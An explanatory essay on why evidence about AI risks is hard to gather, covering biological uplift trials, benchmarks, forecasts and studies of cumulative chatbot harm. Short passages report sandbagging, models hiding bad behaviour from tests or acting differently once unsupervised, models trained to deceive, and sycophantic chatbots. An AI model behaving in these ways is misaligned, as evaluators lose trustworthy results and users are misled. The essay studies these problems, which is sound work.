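# Gathering reliable evidence about AI risks: slow feedback, rare events and observation before deployment

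## What would count as good evidence about an AI risk?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer, the company that trains it, decides whether to release it, to whom and with what safeguards. Governments decide what rules the developer has to follow. Developers and governments both need to know what the model might do once people start using it. Much of what they know comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave.

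Deployment means putting a model to real use. It is internal when only the developer uses the model, and external when customers or the public do. Some risks begin with internal deployment, since developers can put a model to work on their own research and computers before anyone outside has seen it. A test just before public release happens after those risks have begun.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers can act early on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence that may come too late. How hard that choice is depends partly on what the available evidence can show, which varies a good deal between kinds of evidence.

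### From capability to harm

An AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, but several things must happen before anyone comes to harm. The model must have relevant knowledge or skill, which depends on its capability, or what it is able to do. It must also provide that help when asked, which depends on its propensity, or what it tends to do when it has the chance. The person must get further with the model than with the other tools they have, such as a search engine, a difference researchers call uplift. They must then obtain materials, succeed in the laboratory and carry out an attack before anyone stops them.

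Evidence about capability usually comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. They are easy to repeat and make models easy to compare. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. This is a striking result about answering questions, but it is much less clear whether it carries over to work in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict performance there.

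Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed eight developers' tests and found that the public benchmarks developers reported most often had all saturated rapidly, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found many tasks uninformative, but it found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may bear on real-world risk. As one remedy, *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends matching each task to a step on a pathway to harm, so that the scores together give some idea of how far along the pathway a model could get.

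Red-teaming is a more open-ended search in which people, often paid experts, try to make a model misbehave. A single success proves that the behaviour is possible, but Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that it does not prove that the model makes would-be attackers in general more dangerous. Exercises tend to end as soon as harmful content appears, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), and reports on them rarely compare the results with what the same people could have done using ordinary web search.

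Propensity needs its own tests, because a model may refuse to give information that it could provide. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) contains 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse from general users and 144 that it should answer. A perfect score would show that the model refuses and answers the right prompts when people ask directly, but not what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Researchers also put models in constructed situations, such as one where a model has a reason to hide its abilities, and observe what they do. These experiments can establish that a behaviour occurs and under which conditions, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

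To measure uplift, researchers need human trials and, above all, a comparison group. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, asked non-experts to write attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group had only public tools, such as a search engine. Another had an AI model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. By one measure, expert-level instructions appeared in all the domains, but the team confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A benchmark or red-team exercise would have found the expert-level instructions but could not have tested whether they made a difference to the plans.

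Even so, someone with a written plan still has to make the weapon. Researchers cannot lawfully or safely test the remaining steps, so they often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomized controlled trial (a study that assigns people to a treatment by chance) in which mid-2025 models gave no statistically significant overall uplift to novices doing real laboratory work.

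How much the early stages matter depends on the later ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats the chance of completing the whole chain as limited by its hardest stage, at present the physical work and the hands-on skill it requires. The chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the ones before. Suppose three stages each have a 50% chance of success and a fourth has a 1% chance. The whole chain then succeeds about once in 800 attempts. If AI makes one of the easier stages certain to succeed, the figure becomes once in 400. The paper concludes that large gains at the informational stages may not meaningfully affect the risk. The chance in this example does stay below 1%, but it doubles, and whether that is tolerable depends on how many people try and how much harm a success would cause.

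Incident records provide evidence of how people use models in practice. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes five cases of researchers whose work could have supported biological weapons development. One planned experiments on avian influenza over several weeks. Safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used weaker ones, which Anthropic estimated gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. No test could have revealed that this researcher existed. But the estimate of uplift is a judgement made without a comparison group, Anthropic did not assert that any of the five intended harm, and incident records omit cases that went undetected.

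When other kinds of evidence are unavailable, experts can still make forecasts. They can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and forecasting forces them to state their assumptions. But nobody can check a forecast until the event happens or fails to, and for the most serious risks that may be too late to prevent the harm.

In practice, developers combine several kinds of evidence. For its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic ran expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and automated tests as part of one biological risk assessment. Interpreting such evidence still takes a good deal of judgement. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that a later model, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

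### When a test finds nothing

A false positive is a test result that indicates a danger that does not exist. For example, a model might score well on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge by exploiting shortcuts in the questions. A false negative is a result that misses a real danger.

False negatives are the bigger worry with AI models, because a test can miss an ability in many ways. The testers may have asked badly, given the model too little time or left out a tool that a real user would have. The model may have refused, or it may have underperformed because it was being tested, a pattern called sandbagging that researchers have observed in experiments. A failed test therefore can't rule out a dangerous ability under other conditions, though seeing the model do the dangerous thing once is enough to show that it can.

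For example, suppose that 20 of every 100 models have a certain dangerous capability, and that a test catches half of these models but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The base rate, which is how often something occurs among all the cases in which it could occur, is 20%. The test will flag 14 models, 10 of which are dangerous, so a flagged model has about a 71% chance of being dangerous. It will clear the other 86, 10 of which are also dangerous, so a clean result only lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 12%.

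Now suppose the test catches 95% of the dangerous models. It then clears 77 models, one of which is dangerous, so a cleared model has about a 1.3% chance of being dangerous. A clean result can therefore be very informative if the test would almost certainly have found the danger. Nobody knows this catch rate precisely for real AI evaluations, and estimating it is a large part of the work.

A small trial usually has a low chance of detecting a real effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether the Beam model gave novices more help than a rival model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial covered a single pathogen and had few participants, one of them a significant outlier. Reflection, Beam's developer, concluded that neither model offers material uplift, but with data like these it is safer to conclude that the trial did not detect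 any.

A test that finds no dangerous capability is the strongest evidence of low risk when the test is easier than the real task. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about virology is unlikely to be able to guide someone through the laboratory work, so failure on an inexpensive benchmark used to be good evidence of low risk. Anthropic could say that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Once models pass the easy tests, developers can no longer make that argument, and they have no equally inexpensive way to show that the risk is low.

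### Three obstacles

Good studies take time. Marshall and colleagues call uplift trials expensive, slow and ethically constrained. While a team recruits participants and grades their work, developers keep releasing new models. Some harms also develop slowly. If people gradually lose skills because they rely on AI, no study can measure the full effect until they have relied on it for some time.

The worst failures are also rare. If a model does something seriously harmful in one conversation out of a million, a test of a thousand conversations will almost certainly miss it, but a service that handles a million conversations a day will produce about one case daily. The risk of catastrophes is even harder to estimate, because there is no long series of AI-assisted biological attacks to calculate a base rate from.

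The evidence available also depends on who is looking. Developers know what data went into a model, what problems came up in training and how it did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public. Outsiders may see little of a model until it is in use, and even then the developer holds most of the records of how people use it. Anthropic wrote in its misuse report that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its own platform for biological weapons.

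Anthropic's experience with biological risk shows how these obstacles make each other worse. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) explained why it was revising its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its models now passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Actual attacks were too rare to settle the question. Governments and rival companies had to rely largely on Anthropic's own account of its models. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but acknowledged that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking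 the rest of the industry to act.

### An early statement of the problem

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky published *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* on his blog, Cold Takes. He was mainly concerned with AI systems that develop dangerous aims of their own, but much of his argument also applies to people misusing AI. He wished AI safety were like car safety, where a test crash gives a fairly good idea of what happens in a real one, and the worst result of a missed defect tends to be a handful of accidents and a recall. He gave four reasons why AI might be different.

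The "Lance Armstrong problem", named after the cyclist who seemed clean for years while doping, is that a system that behaves well in a test may only have learned to hide bad behaviour. The "King Lear problem" is that a system may behave well while people control it and differently once it has power over them. Karnofsky compared this with the Volkswagen engines that switched on their emissions controls only in the laboratory. Regulators, he supposed, could test those cars on the road, but nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to seize control to see what it does. The "lab mice problem" is that the systems of 2022 were too weak to show the behaviour that most needed study, so researchers were like doctors who could experiment only on mice. The "first contact problem" is that methods that work on human-like systems may fail on systems far more capable than people.

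Researchers have since observed some of what was then speculation. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which contributes to both the Armstrong and the Lear problems, although nobody has run the decisive test of giving a system a real opportunity to take over. The lab mice problem has eased the most. Karnofsky was unsure in 2022 whether an AI could learn to deceive its supervisors even with deliberate training. Researchers have since trained models to produce false information, and the behaviour persisted despite safety measures. Robert Wiblin, introducing a later interview with Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, reports Karnofsky's view that the old situation, in which safety work was mostly theory with little feedback, has "reversed completely". There are still only forecasts about the first contact problem.

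## How long does a careful study take, and is its answer still true when it arrives?

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to teach themselves molecular biology in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time. Marshall and colleagues noted that AI gave novices no statistically significant overall uplift in this trial. It was run by Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do in synthetic biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026. Earlier hands-on studies were short or very small. A pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, had ten participants.

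### The Active Site trial

Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They were told what to produce but not how to produce it. The team treated three of the five tasks as "core": growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Building a virus from scratch would require all three skills, so the main measure was whether a participant completed all three tasks. The team registered this measure before the trial began, which stopped it from picking whichever measure looked best afterwards.

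All participants received four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to two groups. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The team blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and network, including AI summaries in search results. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The trial also met the CONSORT 2025 guidelines for reporting randomized trials.

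Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So the results are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or raising them to about 2.6 times what they were.

Results on individual tasks mostly favoured AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. A gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant, though excluding the people who dropped out loses some of the protection that random assignment provides.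 The internet group did slightly better at assembling DNA.

Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that a novice with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as a novice without it. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true figure with 95% probability according to the model, was 0.74 to 2.62. The team added this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less trust than an analysis specified in advance, but it uses far more of the data. The trial suggests that mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little and probably did not help them enormously.

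### Nine completions

Active Site, a nonprofit, points out in its own account of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the group's completion rate would have been 7.8%, and AI would have looked mildly helpful.

The team had expected many more completions. When it decided how many people to recruit, it assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. What matters for such a decision is statistical power, the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For a 90% chance, and a test that looks only for improvement, a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

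n ≈ 8.6 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where p is the success rate without AI and q is the success rate with it. The team's assumptions give a little over 70 people per group, close to the 75 or so it planned for. But suppose that 6.6% of people succeed without AI and that AI doubles this to 13.2%. The difference between the rates is now much smaller, and because the formula squares it, the trial needs about 350 people per group. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

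One remedy is to measure partial progress, because researchers learn much more from a milestone that half the participants reach than from one that six in a hundred reach. When the team broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. Those leads are weaker evidence than they would be if the steps were independent, since a group that starts better will tend to stay ahead at later steps.

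The low completion rates also left two explanations of the result open. Some people took it as proof that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that text cannot teach, while others thought the models weren't good enough yet. The first view has some support, since participants in both groups of the study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. But a team from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organisation RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found support for the second.

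In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) looked at the planning stage of the DNA task, which people can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed this stage because they had requested the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used them. Only 29 people had a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. So the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%, while the earlier count implied about 21%. Nobody can know how the others would have done with a sound plan. But the models had often given bad advice, and the team found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. At least part of the trial's result therefore reflected faults that developers have since fixed.

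### A year of work and four new models

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, drew lessons from it in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. They had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit the participants before the eight weeks could begin. By comparison, a developer typically has a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and deployment.

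Four new frontier models launched while the trial was running. Two of them came from companies whose models the AI group was using, so the team added one with about two weeks to go and the other in the final week. This kept the comparison current, but it also changed the treatment during the trial. The results came out six months after the last session.

Academic research on AI has the same problem on a larger scale. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that evaluated language models. Among the 2026 publications whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after that successor was released. Most of the delay came before submission, while researchers were choosing models, running studies and writing them up. Of the journal articles that appeared after a successor and had usable records, about 81% reached the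 journal when the successor was already out. Active Site's results came out as a preprint, so peer review did not contribute to the six-month wait. A successor does not make the older finding wrong, as Gabashvili notes, but anyone applying it to the newer model needs a reason to think it still holds.

Righetti doesn't think developers can run a trial like this for every release. He proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first, whose results would help validate the benchmarks that developers run on each new model. Suppose a trial finds modest uplift from models that score around 60% on some benchmark. A later model with a similar score would probably offer similar help. A model that scored 90% would be well outside the range the trial covered, and its developer would have reason for caution until the next trial.

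This works only if the benchmark can still distinguish between models, which many biology benchmarks no longer can. Ellison and colleagues used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each task is and how able each model is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Developers could use the same method to find the tasks that are still worth checking against a trial. Learning how scores relate to what people can do would also take several trials, because each trial gives only one data point. If each trial takes eight weeks to run and six months to report, even a twice-yearly series will give results for models that were new eight months earlier. Righetti expects later trials to be quicker, since much of the first year went into working out how to run one.

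His argument requires that the decision to release a model be meaningfully reversible. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a trial later finds substantial uplift, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The argument fails when a release cannot be rolled back, as when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run their own copy. It also fails when the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away. Even if a developer withdraws a model, users keep any instructions they have already saved.

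Money is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. LAB-Bench, a prominent biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million by Righetti's figures, and most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. He found that people who could run such a study well were scarce. The next trials will also be harder to design. It is arguably more important to learn whether AI helps a team of experts create something new than whether it helps novices repeat something known, but expert teams are hard to recruit and success is hard to define for a task that nobody has done before.

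### What the forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their forecasts with the trial's result.

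| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

*Share of novices who complete all three core tasks, as forecast and as observed*

Most forecasters had expected AI to more than double the completion rate. Without these forecasts, people could easily have said afterwards that they knew novices would struggle. The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, though, so the differences between groups are noisy.

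The institute also asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result, and the median fell to 0.2%. Thirty didn't change their answer, and nine raised it.

That change seems about right, even though it is small for a surprising result. The question covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, and a trial of novices has little bearing on either. It also concerned 2028, by which time people would be using much better models. The forecasters did give such trials some weight, however. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median forecast of the risk roughly doubled,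 to 0.7%.

They did not expect to see anything like that soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. If they are right, a trial of the same size would probably miss the effect again. By the formula above, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 11% would take about 700 people per group. Their forecasts may well be too low, though, since AI benchmark scores have tended to exceed near-term forecasts.

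### Large uplift on a computer

Around the same time, another study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave AI to novices and found a large effect. Participants worked on difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did coding problems either with AI or with only the internet.

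AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, a little more than a threefold increase. The paper's headline figure is that they were 4.16 times more accurate, but its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio. The novices with AI outperformed experts working without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had scores for such experts.

The two studies used much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the models do not explain the difference in results. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the results and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Trained scientists seem to notice a similar difference. According to Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and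 MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

Physical skill is only part of the explanation, since many of the laboratory novices went wrong while planning at a computer. Participants also had different tasks in the two studies. Zhang and colleagues gave people well-formed questions written by experts, and those who passed a question to a good model would often get a good answer. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In the laboratory, participants had to work out for themselves what to ask, decide whether the answer made sense and notice when something had gone wrong. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, even though the models could read images.

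The main measures also differed in strictness. A benchmark score counts each right answer, while the laboratory trial's main measure counted only people who succeeded at three tasks in a row. If AI makes someone 1.25 times as likely to succeed at one task, roughly as it did in cell culture, and doesn't help with the other two, the chance of completing all three rises by the same factor. When that chance starts at only 6.6%, a trial with 153 people is too small to detect the change.

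So both results can be right. In mid-2025, AI helped novices a lot with answering biology questions, and much less, if at all, with completing a long laboratory task. The computer-based result has weaknesses too, since the written problems relied on only ten people. AI gave no advantage on one benchmark, where both groups received the key scientific paper at the start. This suggests that much of AI's help elsewhere came from finding the right information.

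### When nobody will work without AI

Each of these comparisons needs people who are willing and able to do without AI. When METR tried to repeat one of its trials, on computer programming, it found that such people can quickly become scarce.

In early 2025, METR asked experienced programmers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The result surprised many people, including the programmers. That August, METR began a new trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones to see whether the effect had changed. In the meantime, many programmers had started using AI agents, which can do long tasks on their own.

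METR (2026) judged the data from the second trial to be unreliable. Returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New programmers took 4% less time, and that interval also included zero. The larger problem was which programmers took part and which tasks they submitted. More programmers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed," one explained. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

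A trial underestimates the time AI saves if programmers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 25% of the programmer's time, but if the programmer withholds three of the five tasks on which it helps, the trial will measure a saving of only 14%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the blogger TFD (2026), fits this pattern. The estimated time saving was 6% across all tasks but 12% on those where the programmers had expected AI to help substantially, which are the ones they had most reason to withhold.

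METR believes that AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its figures probably understate the gain. But it had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some programmers were also running several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. It would therefore be wrong to say the two trials measured a change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup.

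METR has considered several other designs, each with drawbacks. It could assign people, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI. That would stop participants from holding back particular tasks, but it would make recruitment even harder. METR could pay more for shorter, more intensive experiments. It could also ask people how much time AI saves them, but such estimates were unreliable in the first trial.

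Another solution is to let everyone use AI and compare models. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program for training AI models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the task was fixed, nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best.

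This was a pilot with a single task, and it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI at all. For many release decisions, though, it is more useful to know how much a new model adds to what people already have, and a comparison between models measures that directly. But small increases compound. If five successive models each give 1.3 times as much help as the one before, no single comparison looks alarming, but the fifth gives about 3.7 times as much help as the model that preceded the first.

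Biology trials still have control groups, but keeping them takes some effort. Active Site had to block AI at two levels, and four of the 76 people in its internet group still reported occasionally using AI tools for study. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions. As AI is built into search engines and other everyday software, fewer and fewer people will use the internet without AI, as an "internet only" group is meant to. Keeping a group away from AI will be harder still in studies that need months of exposure, such as studies of dependence on AI.

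### What carries over to the next model

Active Site has committed to repeating its trial as models improve. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work, and suggested that these could find greater uplift. Developers have run uplift trials of 2026 models, including Anthropic's trials of Mythos Preview, but these tested written protocols rather than laboratory work. The best laboratory evidence therefore concerns models that are more than a year old.

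How far that evidence still applies depends a good deal on the kind of finding. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. By that standard, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger.

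The findings that no longer held were mostly about things that models could not do. In 2023, for example, researchers found that 55% of the references in literature reviews written by ChatGPT were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, they rarely got a fake reference. Findings about models' preferences and judgement, such as their tendency to favour their own work when grading, held up better. Social biases and vulnerability to users who try to get around safeguards had weakened but not gone away.

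This is a problem for safety testing because the most reassuring results are usually findings about what models cannot do. If a trial shows that an old model gives substantial help, a more capable successor can probably give at least as much, unless its developer has added safeguards that prevent it. A finding that the old model gives little help is much weaker evidence about the successor. The laboratory trial's modest estimate is evidence of this weaker kind, and the faults that the SecureBio and RAND team found in the 2025 models' advice are of a sort that tend to diminish in later models.

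Findings about people and institutions can stay true for longer. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) contrasts a ranking of models, which one new release can overturn, with findings about students' trust in AI or the way a clinic organises its work. It recommends that researchers name the exact system they tested, date their claims and publish updates as additions, so readers can see what has changed. The Active Site paper already does some of this by including "Mid-2025" in its title.

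That trial's measurement of novices without AI is probably its most reusable result. Experts had disagreed widely about how many beginners could do this work at all, and the trial found that about 6.6% could under its conditions. Later studies can also reuse its tasks, scoring and step-by-step records. If it becomes too difficult to keep new participants away from AI, a later team could use the 76 people from 2025 as its comparison group. That would be weaker than using a newly randomized group, because the new participants would differ from the old ones in ways nobody had measured, and most would already have had much more practice with AI.

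## How can harms that build up over months or years be measured?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot after every quarrel whether the quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, and none breaks a rule. After months of this, the person may find it hard to consider any other explanation. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use a similar example in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* to explain how a model could pass every test of its individual answers and still harm someone.

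To find harms that build up over months or years, researchers have to study what a person asked, what the model replied and how the person changed over that time. These harms include emotional dependence on a chatbot, delusions that worsen as a chatbot goes along with them, skills that fade and opinions that slowly shift. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says that helping AI systems recognise risks that become clear only over time is a "difficult, long-term challenge", since the signals may be scattered across ordinary conversations.

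Some effects seem to need repetition. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 talk to one only once. Some versions of the model acted like a friend, with jokes and simulated emotions, and others were impersonal. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. People also grew sadder about their conversations ending, especially with the friendly versions, although much of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. A month with a friendly version made people more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. A developer that compared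 these versions only in single conversations would have measured the friendly ones' appeal at its highest and missed the later attachment.

### Heavy users and lonely users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The assigned conditions made no detectable difference to any of these, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes.

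The study does not establish that heavy use caused the harm. The team randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond what the study required, so heavy users may have differed from light users before they started.

Self-selection of this kind can make a harmless or even helpful chatbot look harmful. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people are lonely, and a chatbot has no effect on anyone. If 60% of the lonely people and 10% of the others become heavy users, there will be 250 heavy users, 180 of them lonely. So 72% of heavy users will be lonely, compared with 16% of the 750 light users. If the chatbot instead helps a third of the lonely heavy users stop being lonely, heavy users will still be three times as likely to be lonely as light users (48% compared with 16%).

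Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring loneliness at the start and comparing people who began equally lonely. But this doesn't account for later events. A breakup in the second week, for example, may make someone lonelier and also lead them to talk to the chatbot more.

Cause and effect may also run in both directions. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which people turned to AI companions because they were lonely, and continued use could then deepen their isolation. Social media researchers have long studied similar loops, called reinforcing spirals, in which people choose posts that suit their views, the posts influence those views, and the new views affect what they choose next. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the loop could be tighter with chatbots, because a feed mostly selects from existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a reply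 to the user's latest objection.

### Two weeks without AI

Because researchers can't randomly assign people to years of heavy use, some have randomly assigned them to take a break instead. Earlier studies did this with Facebook and Instagram. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did the same with 625 American ChatGPT users, asking about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

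Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that took a two-week break from ChatGPT than in the comparison group, roughly enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. The group was still less lonely two weeks after the break ended. It had also seen more people in person during the break. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked relatives or colleagues for help. The team found no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

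This is some of the best causal evidence so far that everyday AI use can affect people's social lives. But participants knew how long they had to go without AI, which could have influenced their answers. The team recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably missed the most dependent users. A two-week break cannot show what years of use have already done. People who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the break, which is consistent with a harm that builds up, but early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. Breaks like this may be one of the few practical experiments left as people who never use AI become scarce.

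Researchers can also give every participant an AI model and vary how it behaves. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The trial included a sycophantic model, which routinely affirmed users' views, and a neutral one. People with the sycophantic model were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of people preferred the sycophantic model to a neutral one and a challenging one, so users' choices may be a poor guide to longer-term effects.

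Other trials have found weaker effects. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) studied 183 people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, after 21 days, daily chats with an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with word games, and that the word games were more habit-forming.

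An average can also hide very different experiences. In one study of adolescents that Li and colleagues cite, social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. An average change of 0.10 standard deviations could mean that everyone changed slightly, or that one person in twenty changed by two standard deviations and the rest did not change. The second would be much more worrying, but a trial of a few hundred people may be too small to distinguish the two.

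### People who leave and models that change

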